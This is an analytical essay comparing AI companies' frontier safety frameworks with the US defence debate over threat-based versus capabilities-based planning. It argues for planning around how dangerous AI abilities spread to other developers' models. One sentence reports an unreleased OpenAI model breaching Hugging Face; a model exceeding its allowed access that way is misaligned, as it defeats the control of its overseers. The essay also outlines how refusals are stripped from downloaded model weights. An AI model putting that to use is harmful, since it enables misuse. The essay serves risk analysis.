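# Planning for capability diffusion instead of specific models in frontier AI safety frameworks

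## What do AI safety frameworks do now, and what would planning for diffusion change?

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Under most of these policies, a company tests one of its own models for a dangerous ability and uses the result to decide how tightly to guard that model. Other developers' models may then gain the same ability, and some of those developers let anyone download their models. Companies and governments can tie their precautions to individual models, to the expected spread of an ability across many developers and users, or to both.

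Suppose that in January, company A finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. A offers the model only through its own servers. It trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, filters inputs and outputs, bans abusive accounts, and limits the strongest cyber functions to security teams it has vetted. In June, company B publishes a model with the same ability for anyone to download. Within days, somebody posts a copy that no longer refuses anything.

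In June, A has kept every promise in its framework and its model is as well guarded as it was in January, but a criminal who wants the ability no longer needs A's model.

### Why the guards come off a downloaded model

A's model is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models when it appears. B's model may be slightly less capable overall but just as good at finding software flaws. The difference that matters here is who holds the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and change them.

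Some of A's safeguards are in the weights, since A trained the model to refuse. The rest operate around the model: filters and account checks on A's servers, and staff who investigate abuse. A person who downloads B's weights gets only the trained refusals, whatever other safeguards B runs on its own site, and more training can undo those refusals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to remove safeguards: retrain the model on harmful examples, reverse its earlier safety training, or delete the parts of the code that block harmful uses. B also can't take the release back. Hosting sites can remove copies, which delays casual misusers, but a motivated person can keep a private copy, and B can't make that person install a fix.

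An open release is not dangerous if the model is too weak to help an attacker even without its refusals. Open weights also have large benefits, because poorer institutions can build on models they could not afford to train and outside researchers can inspect them. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering what it learns from. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times better than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also note OpenAI's report that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its danger thresholds even after being deliberately retrained to cause harm. In the opening case, B's model is dangerous because it can help an attacker and has no durable safeguard to prevent that.

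Theft would take A's model out of A's control, as publication did with B's, so frameworks cover the security of weights as well as the behaviour of products. METR points out that safeguards on a deployed model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers.

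### The if-then logic of a framework

Most frameworks are built on a conditional rule that if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain mitigations in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, already took this form. It matched levels of capability with the mitigations each would need, and Anthropic undertook to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version more formally. A company picks measurable indicators of risk and control, each with a threshold. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one, and if it can't, the company stops developing or deploying until it can.

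Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out most of these steps in one table. It starts with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if it can describe a plausible route to such harm and measure progress along that route. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not already cause it in that way without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

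A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. Because that date is fixed, the threshold does not rise as other companies' models improve.

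In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI then evaluates the model, trying to draw out its full ability so that the tests don't underestimate it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. If the model is rated High for biological capability, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before offering it to outsiders, and must secure the weights. If the model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI also needs protections during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Until it has worked out what protections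 would be good enough, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI had to apply the cyber rule in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company tightened protection of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. By 1 September, it was sure that Astra had Critical ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections. It planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to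 a small group of testers first.

Those protections include refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch requests the model doesn't refuse. If someone had stolen the weights, their copy would have kept the refusals but not the other two protections.

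It is harder to tell how much of OpenAI's slowdown was due to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a different unreleased OpenAI model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the version 2 wording may not last.

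Other companies' commitments are often looser than the ideal. METR found that all twelve frameworks it reviewed included safeguards for deployed models, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. They found many phrases such as "may consider", even for decisions as large as a pause. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may well do more or less than it has promised.

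### Model-based and diffusion-based triggers

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities that another developer's model could also have, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Yet the duties begin only when one of OpenAI's own models reaches a threshold. Frameworks in general work this way. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines thresholds as showing when the risks of "a given model or system" call for a closer look or heavier safeguards. This is a model-based trigger, meaning a rule that requires a mitigation when a particular model reaches a threshold.

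In the opening case, A's trigger goes off in January, but whether one goes off in June depends on B. If B has a framework like OpenAI's, its own tests should stop the release, because B cannot keep misuse safeguards on weights it gives away. If B has no framework, there is no trigger. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six organisations, including Mistral AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit but had published no framework when it was compiled. Developers who never signed have not promised to publish one.

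Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the first model that has it to other models, developers and users, as happened between January and June. B might have worked out the method independently or used distillation, which means training its model on answers collected from A's. The diffusion lag is the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, usually in an open-weight model. The lag is five months in the made-up case. Bengio and colleagues put the general gap between the best closed and open models at less than a year in early 2026.

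A diffusion-based trigger requires a mitigation by the date when people expect an ability to be widely available, whoever supplies it. Some defence planners similarly prepare for the ways an enemy might fight without forecasting who the enemy will be. Under such a trigger, A would still use its January test result to decide how to treat its own model, but everyone else could also use it as a warning of what strangers may be able to do by June.

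| Who | Under a model-based trigger | Under a diffusion-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Guards the model and its weights before release in January | Also warns defenders in January and helps them find and fix flaws before June |
| Company B | Tests its model before the June release and holds the weights back, if it has a framework | Faces the same duty as before; the others prepare in case B releases anyway |
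| Software makers and network operators | Have no duty | Fix flaws, divide up their networks and test offline backups by June |
| Government | Has no duty, unless a law covers A or B | Estimates the date, and funds or orders the defences that nobody else will pay for |

The deadline in the right-hand column is June, but work on the defence has to begin earlier. The latest safe starting date is the date of the first crossing, plus the lag, minus the time the defence takes to build. If a round of software repairs takes three months, it has to begin by March, two months after A's tests, which leaves some slack. If the dangerous ability is biological, the defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, networks that detect outbreaks early, and vaccine stockpiles. A stockpile that takes eighteen months would have to be started thirteen months before A's model existed, so the decision to start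 would have to rest on a forecast rather than a test result.

Perhaps the main weakness of the diffusion-based approach is that its trigger depends on a guess about other people's future models, and most of the people who would have to act do not work for an AI company. With a model-based trigger, the company can test a model it already has and then apply safeguards it controls. A company's framework can oblige it to warn a hospital, but can't oblige the hospital to update its computers. Bengio and colleagues add that developers bear only part of the harm they risk causing, and have limited incentive and ability to pay for society's defences. They also found little concrete evidence on how well most such defences work against AI-enabled harm.

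Current frameworks include some duties to help others prepare. OpenAI is to contribute to pandemic preparedness at the Critical level in biology, and to better cyberdefence tools at the High level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response once AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also writes there that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers. But neither company ties these duties to a date by which the capability is likely to be widely available, so in the opening case these duties would not settle how much help A owes the defenders or whether A must provide it before June.

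A's safeguards still matter a great deal to those defenders, because if A had published its weights in January, or if someone had stolen and shared them then, the lag would have been zero and the software makers would have had no time to work.

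## What was the defence dispute over threat-based and capabilities-based planning?

A government that buys a warship today may still own it in thirty years, and it can't know whom it will be fighting by then. American defence planners have tried two ways of dealing with this uncertainty. Threat-based planning sizes and designs forces against named adversaries and scenarios, while capabilities-based planning prepares for a range of ways an adversary might fight, without relying on a forecast of who it will be. The dispute over them resembles the choice between planning for a specific AI model and planning for the spread of a capability. The US Department of Defense announced a switch to capabilities-based planning in 2001. By 2018 it was again building its strategy around named rivals, mainly China and Russia, and critics had spent years blaming the switch for wasted money and neglected strategy.

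### A named enemy as a measure of enough

To decide how many aircraft to buy, a defence planner needs to know what the aircraft must do. For most of the Cold War, US aircraft had to be able to fight the Soviet Union. From 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense, planners took the largest threat they could see and wrote one or two detailed scenarios around it. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), RAND analyst Paul K. Davis calls this the bounding-threat method. RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.

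A scenario of this kind specified the enemy, the size and make-up of its forces, the warning time and the days when each side would move and fight. Analysts could then play out the war on paper. If the planned force lost, it was too small or of the wrong kind, and if it won easily, some of the money could go elsewhere.

Davis describes the method as a trick that worked reasonably well for decades. Secretaries of defense knew that their forces would fight wars unlike the one in the scenario. But the Soviet Union could threaten the United States all over the world, on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force large and varied enough to face it could also do most other things.

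After the Soviet Union collapsed, planners needed another test. In 1993, Secretary Les Aspin set the standard of being able to defeat two regional enemies at nearly the same time. Planners usually assumed these would be Iraq, attacking Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and North Korea, attacking South Korea. General Colin Powell had suggested two generic wars in 1990, one in the east and one in the west, but Aspin thought they were too abstract. The two-war standard still produced a number, but over the following years, by Davis's account, planners based it on larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than either country seemed likely to have.

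Making the enemy bigger could also make the test easier, because a huge army takes time to assemble and its preparations give warning. Davis found that the official scenarios, often called worst cases, were very optimistic about some things, such as warning time and well-stocked bases near the fighting. A force could pass the test and still lose to a smaller army that attacked without warning. In studies Davis had worked on in the 1990s, the outcome depended less on the last division or air wing in the force than on what the United States could use in the first days.

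Others suspected that the standard survived because it suited the armed services. In *The Next National Defense Strategy*, Hoffman (2025) recalls that a commission set up by Congress in 1997 worried that the two-war standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure". Frank Hoffman, a former Marine and senior Pentagon official, had proposed a compromise around that time, which was to size the current force for one war and use the second to develop the future force.

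### The switch of 2001

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* was published on 30 September 2001 but had been largely finished before the attacks of 11 September. In the foreword, Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that it aimed to replace a threat-based model with a capabilities-based one, which "focuses more on how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary is or where the war takes place.

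The main reason was that the department no longer trusted its forecasts. In the Cold War, planners knew which regions mattered most. Since then, American forces had gone to virtually every continent, against very different opponents. Ballistic missiles were spreading faster than US intelligence had expected. Terrorist groups, some without state support, could do enormous damage. The department thought it could still anticipate the means an adversary would use, such as surprise, missiles, attacks on computer networks or chemical and biological weapons. It could then protect its bases, satellites and networks, whoever attacked them.

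The 2001 review broke less with the past than the foreword suggests. According to Hoffman's table of official standards, it still based its requirements on a number of wars. The forces had to defeat two enemies swiftly, and one of them so decisively that its regime could be replaced. The department also concluded that its existing forces could generally carry out the new strategy at moderate risk. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more analysis before anyone relied on that conclusion.

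Capabilities-based planning still had no official definition in 2007, although staff across the Pentagon had reorganised their work around it. Officials also used the word "capability" variously for an objective, the tasks that would achieve it and the units that would carry out those tasks.

### Davis's method

Davis wrote his 2002 monograph for the Office of the Secretary of Defense to show how the department could put capabilities-based planning into practice. He defines it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges and circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. The budget is part of the definition because a planner with unlimited money could prepare for everything and would not need a method.

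Planners begin by listing conflicts that could plausibly happen. Davis's list has fifteen, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states, a war between India and Pakistan and an American campaign against drug lords in Latin America. At this stage the planners only name the conflicts, and the list is meant to stretch their imagination.

Planners then open up each name into what Davis calls a scenario space, meaning all the ways in which that conflict might unfold. He sorts the things that can vary into six groups:

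- the political setting, including allies and warning time;
- each side's aims and strategy;
- the size and type of the forces;
- how well those forces actually fight;
- terrain and weather;
- the remaining assumptions, such as how fast an army moves.

"Iraq invades Kuwait" could mean an attack with two weeks' warning and every Saudi airfield open to American aircraft, or an attack without warning after Iraq has frightened the Saudis into keeping the airfields shut. The two wars would require quite different forces. Davis found that planners could often learn much less from a scenario's name than from assumptions buried deep in the databases.

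Next, the department's leaders choose a few missions that need their attention and decide how to measure success. They can leave out whatever the services will do anyway. Davis thinks it would be silly for a Secretary of Defense to spend time urging the Air Force to win control of the air. One mission he chooses is halting an invading army quickly, which he measures by how far the army gets. A possible goal is to stop it within 100 kilometres, roughly the depth of Kuwait.

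Analysts then test several options, each a package of forces, weapons, bases and command arrangements, across the scenario space. For the halting mission, Davis reduces the problem to five variables: the invader's speed, the number of armoured vehicles it can lose before it stops, the number of days that air defences keep American aircraft away, the number of aircraft and missile launchers in place on the first day, and the number of vehicles that each aircraft or launcher destroys per day.

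One of his successful cases assumes that the equivalent of 100 F-16 fighters is in place, that each destroys four vehicles a day, and that the Americans get past the air defences within a day. It also assumes that the enemy advances only 35 kilometres a day and gives up after losing 1,000 vehicles. An enemy that moves much faster, or whose air defences hold out for long, gets too far. Such an analysis produces a map of the conditions in which each option works. Davis prefers that to a single score because almost any force will do well in some conditions.

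Finally, somebody has to choose. Davis shows how with a scorecard full of invented numbers. It rates each possible purchase on its value in two kinds of conflict, its effect on the management of the forces and its effect on allies and would-be enemies. Every rating gets a weight, and the scorecard compares the total with the cost. A package of small bombs costing $50 million lifts the total from 5.0 to 6.2. A large package of command and surveillance equipment lifts it further, to 7.0, but costs $2 billion and comes last in the ranking. (Davis divides the whole score by the cost, including the 5.0 that the existing force would get anyway, which flatters cheap items. Dividing only the improvement by the cost gives the same order here.)

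The weights are a matter of opinion, so Davis has people with different priorities fill in the same scorecard. One might care most about being ready for a war next year, another about new kinds of forces for a war in fifteen years. A purchase that ranks near the top for all of them is probably a good buy.

### A small example

A simplified version of the halting problem, with invented numbers, shows how the official scenario can mislead. Suppose a country can afford one of three equally priced forces and wants to stop anyone who invades its ally from advancing more than 100 kilometres. The invaders advance 35 kilometres a day until they have lost a certain number of vehicles.

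The home force destroys 1,000 vehicles a day, but it takes five days to arrive and needs airfields near the fighting. If the neighbours keep those airfields closed, it has to fly from far away and destroys only 250 a day. The forward force, made up of ships and long-range bombers already in the region, destroys 500 a day from the first day, whatever the neighbours decide. The mixed force is half of each.

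| Invasion | Home force | Forward force | Mixed force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days' warning, airfields open, 2,000 vehicles to destroy | 70 km | 140 km | 93 km |
| Two days' warning, airfields open, 1,000 vehicles | 140 km | 70 km | 117 km |
| No warning, airfields open, 1,000 vehicles | 210 km | 70 km | 140 km |
| Ten days' warning, airfields shut, 1,000 vehicles | 140 km | 70 km | 93 km |

If the top row is the official scenario, the home force is clearly the best force to buy. It destroys the 2,000 vehicles in two days, while the invaders advance 70 kilometres. Yet it misses the goal in the other three rows, even though those invasions are all smaller. With no warning, for example, the invaders have already advanced 175 kilometres when the home force arrives, and they cover another 35 while it destroys their 1,000 vehicles.

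The table doesn't show which force to buy. The forward force meets the goal in three rows out of four but fails in the largest war. If losing that war would destroy the ally, while the others would be border raids, counting rows is a bad way to choose. The mixed force meets the goal in the top and bottom rows and overshoots it by 17 kilometres in the row with two days' warning, so a little more money might be enough to meet the goal there too. A planner who looked only at the official scenario would have missed this trade-off.

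### How much is enough without a named enemy?

A force tested against one scenario either passes or fails, but if there are four, somebody has to decide how many it must pass, and a bigger budget could always cover another scenario. In a 2016 article, Tony Balasevicius wanted to return to threat-based planning because it offers "clear and identifiable benchmarks". *Bad Idea* (2017), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, cites his article.

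Andrew Krepinevich made a more specific complaint in 2018, as a member of a bipartisan commission that Congress had asked to assess the new defence strategy. In his own views, added to the commission's report, *Providing for the Common Defense* (Edelman and Roughead, 2018), he pointed out that its seven operational challenges for the armed forces were almost identical to the goals of the 2001 review, and that most of them were not challenges at all. One was to develop a shared system of communications and surveillance that "supports warfare of the future". He objected that this describes something to build without stating the problem it is meant to solve, which leaves no way to judge when the system is good enough.

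Krepinevich wanted planning to focus on at most five or six challenges, ranked by priority, each a real problem that an adversary poses. One of his examples is defending American interests along the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, against a larger, technically advanced Chinese force. The United States had no major military rival in 2001 but had two by 2018, so he did not think the earlier planners had been foolish.

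Davis had already conceded much of this. He writes that there is no rigorous way to decide how much to spend on one capability rather than another. He also rules out the shortcut of multiplying each war's probability by its damage. A war may be unlikely because the United States is ready for it, and cutting forces because the war seems unlikely might make it likely.

He answers that, in practice, planners have often set useful targets without tying them to one war. They have measured transport aircraft and ships by how much cargo they can move in a day and how far, and naval presence by the share of time a carrier spends in a region. In the 1970s, the department aimed to have ten American divisions ready to fight in Europe ten days after mobilisation began, and it used that target to push through the storage of duplicate equipment there.

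These examples only partly support him. The cargo measure is useful in almost any war, but planners still used scenarios to decide how much cargo was enough. The ten-division target rested partly on estimates of how fast the Soviet Union could mobilise. A general measure can show whether a force is improving, but planners may still need to consider a particular enemy to decide when it is good enough.

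### Does the method leave out the enemy's strategy?

Colonel Michael Pietrucha made an angry case against capabilities-based planning in a 2015 essay for USNI News. His model was AirLand Battle, the doctrine the US Army unveiled in 1981 for fighting the Soviet army in Central Europe. Its designers had studied the terrain and how the Soviets fought and supplied their forces. The doctrine then shaped what the Army bought, how it trained and where it stationed its troops. Pietrucha argued that after 2001, planners prepared to fight a collection of weapons without specifying which country held them, who its allies were or what it wanted.

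Pietrucha's best example is a stealthy, short-range fighter. It would have been excellent in Europe in 1990, because NATO had plenty of hardened airfields close to the likely front. But distances in the western Pacific are vast. He counts Okinawa as the only viable base for short-range fighters against China, and Chinese missiles could destroy it. He would put range and payload well ahead of stealth there, and would rather have bombers. A planner who asks only whether stealth is useful in general would miss this difference.

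Davis's method should still reveal this problem, because his scenario space includes the enemy's strategy. One of his examples is an enemy that threatens its neighbours with weapons of mass destruction if they let the Americans use their bases. In the small example above, shutting the airfields is enough to expose the home force's weakness, even though the enemy is unnamed. The fighter is a good argument against careless capabilities-based planning, which the department may well have practised.

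Pietrucha's objection about deterrence is harder for Davis to answer. Pietrucha argues that to deter a government, you have to know what it wants and convince it that it will not gain by attacking, and that better technology alone will not do this. A planner cannot learn what a particular leadership fears by varying distances and warning times. His evidence is weaker than his argument. He lists adversaries who acted anyway, including Russia in Ukraine, China in the South China Sea and al-Qaeda, but admits that nobody can tell who was deterred. He cannot show that any of them would have held back if the Pentagon had planned differently.

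### Who really decides what to buy?

Pietrucha's essay also quotes Sharon Burke, an assistant secretary of defense, who joked that capabilities-based planning meant officials had lost track of the enemy but "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". The serious point is that if the range of possible wars is wide enough, almost every weapon will look indispensable in one of them, and its supporters can cite that one. In the small example, a supporter of the home force would need to cite only the top row.

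Davis tries to guard against this by putting costs on the scorecard and checking whether a purchase still looks good when the weights change. In his hypothetical example, some F-22 stealth fighters would be extremely valuable but larger orders would rank low, because the aircraft matters most early in a campaign. He says the method works only if the process is honest, a strong and impartial office controls the analysis and the cost figures, and leaders are willing to decide without proof.

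Threat-based planning has the same weakness. The 1997 commission accused the two-war standard, which was based on named enemies, of protecting existing forces. Each service's share of the budget also stayed stable for decades, while the threats and the total budget changed greatly. That suggests bargaining among the services mattered more than the planning method.

By 2009, after years of US fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the most influential complaint had become that planners were buying for wars in the distant future while soldiers lacked what they needed in the current ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) quotes Ralph Peters, a columnist and retired Army officer, who compared the Pentagon to a man who goes out to buy flood insurance while his hilltop house is on fire. General James Mattis worried that the public might not support spending on something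 so vague. Defence Secretary Robert Gates moved money towards what he called "real threats". He planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, and the Air Force turned towards drones and other aircraft suited to smaller wars.

The magazine responds by blaming threat-based planning for a series of surprises: the Gulf War, Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September, the Iraqi insurgency and the revival of the Taliban. But the last two came after the Pentagon switched in 2001 to capabilities-based planning, which was supposed to prepare it for surprises. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, whose fighter jets were losing priority under Gates, but it recommended a mixture of both approaches.

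The 1991 Gulf War is weak evidence for any side because every side claims it. Pietrucha credits the threat-based AirLand Battle with producing the army that won. The magazine credits broad capabilities, above all the stealth aircraft that Secretary Harold Brown had started in the late 1970s, and notes that nobody mentioned Iraq when senators questioned the incoming secretary, Dick Cheney, in March 1989. Davis traces the forces back to a 1979 study of the Persian Gulf, of which he was the lead author. He presents it as capabilities-based planning by a team that disdained particular scenarios, although the team used an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait as its illustration.

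### Threats as test cases

Davis's study of the Gulf would be hard to place in either school, and CSIS argues that the opposition between the two is largely false. Both kinds of planners study threats but differ in how many they study. CSIS says nobody today wants to prepare for just two wars specified in advance to the last detail, which is what threat-based planning originally meant. Many of its admirers simply like having the word "threat" in the name. The history of the two official scenarios supports studying a wider range of threats, since the United States ended up invading Iraq and North Korea has not invaded the South.

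Davis had made the same point in 2002, calling the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring. He wrote that nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against some abstract danger. He wanted to correct the dependence on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also attributed the fault in the older analysis more to its single scenarios than to its use of threats.

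On this account, planners use threats as test cases. Russia and China were on Davis's list of fifteen conflicts from the start, and a planner testing a fighter's range has to imagine an enemy's missiles hitting an airfield. CSIS blames the confusion on the 2001 review, which it says described capabilities-based planning extraordinarily badly. Readers of Rumsfeld's foreword could easily conclude that it no longer mattered who the enemy was.

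With the dispute over names settled, a disagreement about money remains. CSIS describes it as a choice between gaps that planners can already see and needs that may arise later. An air force that is fairly sure its next war will be over Taiwan still has to decide how much to spend preparing for that war and how much to hold back in case it is wrong. The surer it is, the more useful a detailed scenario becomes. Krepinevich and Davis could agree on all of this and still divide the budget differently, because Krepinevich was writing in 2018 about rivals he could already identify.

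### Named rivals again

The 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition with China and Russia central to the size and shape of American forces. Hoffman sums up its wartime standard as defeating one great power while deterring another adversary from taking the opportunity to start a second war elsewhere. In peacetime, the forces were to defend the homeland, deter nuclear attack, deter aggression in three regions and limit terrorism.

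The department's leaders set the standard at one great-power war partly because years of budget limits had left the forces underfunded and poorly prepared. They accepted some risk of a second war between 2018 and 2022, and chose to spend on modern weapons rather than a larger force. A leader with the same view of China but more money, or less tolerance for risk, could have set the standard at two wars.

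Edelman and Roughead, who chaired the commission on which Krepinevich sat, backed the focus on China and Russia. But the commission found that the strategy lacked a clear account of how the United States would beat either country. It warned that, at current funding, US forces might not be able to fight one while keeping the peace elsewhere, and it suggested raising the budget by three to five per cent a year after inflation. The Biden administration's 2022 strategy kept a version of the same standard, with much more elaborate scenario testing, and drew the same criticism.

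Hoffman thinks that counting wars is the wrong way to size a force. Congress is unlikely to pay for two major wars just because a strategy demands it, so he expects that planning for two would produce a large force with about 70 per cent of the people and modern equipment it needs, ready for neither war. He also doubts that an enemy would rush to exploit an American war elsewhere, since the Soviet Union did not attack in Europe while the United States was fighting in Korea and Vietnam. But the Soviet Union may have held back because enough American forces stayed in Europe to stop it, which is the same problem that Davis had pointed out about unlikely wars.

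His alternative is to plan around six missions, in order of priority: defend the homeland, deter aggression in Asia with allies, provide a modern nuclear deterrent, conduct unconventional warfare and counterterrorism, deter aggression in Europe with allies, and improve security in space. Two are specific to a region, and the rest are jobs that the forces must do whoever the enemy is. Planners who count overseas wars can easily overlook some of these jobs, such as protecting American ports and power stations from hackers, or underestimate their cost. American nuclear forces alone will cost an estimated $756 billion from 2023 to 2032.

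The European mission is partly a hedge. Forces designed only to defend Taiwan would consist mostly of ships and aircraft, and Hoffman worries that they would be ill-suited to other crises. Planning for Europe as well keeps tanks and anti-tank weapons in the force.

Ranking the missions still doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Defending the homeland comes first, but Hoffman reports that numerous experts doubt a comprehensive missile defence of the United States could be cost-effective in the foreseeable future, so ranking it first can't mean funding it until the danger is gone. In his view, the amounts depend on judgements about risk and on the money available. He would still have planners work out what it would take to defeat particular opponents, as one input among several.

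## Which lessons from defence planning apply to AI?

AI researchers have only recently drawn on the Pentagon's dispute. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities-based planning "has yet to be applied seriously to AI" and try applying it to government crisis planning. They object to governments ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. For example, influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

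Comparing a single AI model with a single named enemy goes further than the sources do. The argument relies on analogy, and parts of it are weak.

### Two meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" makes the two fields look more alike than they are. In defence planning, a capability is usually something the defender can do. Davis describes it as the "general potential or wherewithal" to deal with a range of challenges. In his view, aircraft and tanks provide a capability only if commanders can use them to complete a mission such as stopping an invasion. Mengesha and colleagues use the word in the same sense. Each of their capabilities pairs an action with a target, so "contain" and "deployment" together mean that a government can contain an AI system already in use.

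In a frontier AI safety framework, a capability is something a model can do, usually something alarming, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Safety teams test for these capabilities and hope not to find them, whereas defence planners want more capability.

AI companies' policies are full of capability thresholds, but these thresholds concern what a model can do, while capabilities-based planning also requires knowing what defenders can do. The similar terms could lead readers to conclude that the companies already practise capabilities-based planning. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) even uses the heading "Capability-based risk assessment". A company can test whether its model writes good ransomware without learning whether any hospital could restore its records after an attack.

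The US Department of Defense added to the confusion in 2001 by using "capability" for both the means an adversary might employ and what American forces would need in response. Correia (2019) warned that the more ambiguous the concept is, the more subjective the resulting plans become. In AI, a model's dangerous ability corresponds to the adversary's means, and "capability diffusion" refers to the spread of that ability. A plan for diffusion has to build defenders' capabilities, so that organisations such as software makers and health agencies can do particular things by a particular date.

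### How the terms line up

| Defence planning | Nearest counterpart in AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Named adversary | Named model or developer | Poorly: a model that people misuse is closer to a weapon than to an enemy |
| Range of ways to fight | Range of harmful uses, such as attacking networks or making a pathogen | Well: planners can prepare for either without knowing who will attack |
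| Force requirement | Social defences, such as software repairs, DNA screening and vaccine stocks | Fairly well, but nobody can order all of them |
| Defence budget | Limited money, staff and computing power for safety | Poorly: many organisations hold separate budgets |

Davis's criticism of fixed scenarios is the lesson that applies best to AI. In the opening example of companies A and B, a plan built only around A's model covers one scenario, in which the attacker has to access the model through A's servers. A hospital's offline backups would also help against ransomware if B published its weights or someone stole A's, though they would not stop an attacker from leaking stolen records.

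In his article for the Mackenzie Institute, Balasevicius argued that threat-based planning suits a single known threat and capabilities-based planning suits uncertain ones. By that test, AI needs both, because planners can name the few companies likely to train the next frontier model but not everyone who will be running an equally good model two years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to build a range of scenarios, including some in which AI advances very quickly, instead of preparing for one predicted date.

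### How much defence is enough?

Even before the 2001 review, a study from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute observed that the two-war yardstick was inadequate but had no clear replacement. It is also unclear what yardstick a plan for diffusion should use. A goal such as "make society resilient to AI-enabled cyberattacks" is as vague as the ones Krepinevich complained about, because nobody could tell when it had been met.

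Model-based rules do better here because a company can at least measure its model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and testers compare their success rates. The result shows how much the model helps an attacker, but planners would need other information to decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

Davis suggests measuring defences by, for example, the number of cities that rescue and decontamination teams could support at once. A cyber equivalent might be the number of hospitals that have repaired a dangerous flaw by the time attackers can find it with a downloaded model. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals need the repair, crews can handle 150 a month and the diffusion lag is five months. The crews will have reached 750 hospitals by the deadline, and would have to work a third faster to finish. If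 the lag is only three months, they will have reached 450. These numbers are invented, but with real ones a planner could estimate the cost of the shortfall.

It is harder to decide whether all 1,000 hospitals need the repair by then. Davis recalls that the Pentagon decided it only needed to be able to parachute in a brigade instead of a whole division, largely because planners had trouble identifying circumstances that called for a division, and the ability to drop one was expensive to maintain. A plan for diffusion would also need concrete cases, because one gang attacking one chain of hospitals requires far fewer repair crews and spare beds than a hundred copycats attacking in the same week.

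### Who would use the model?

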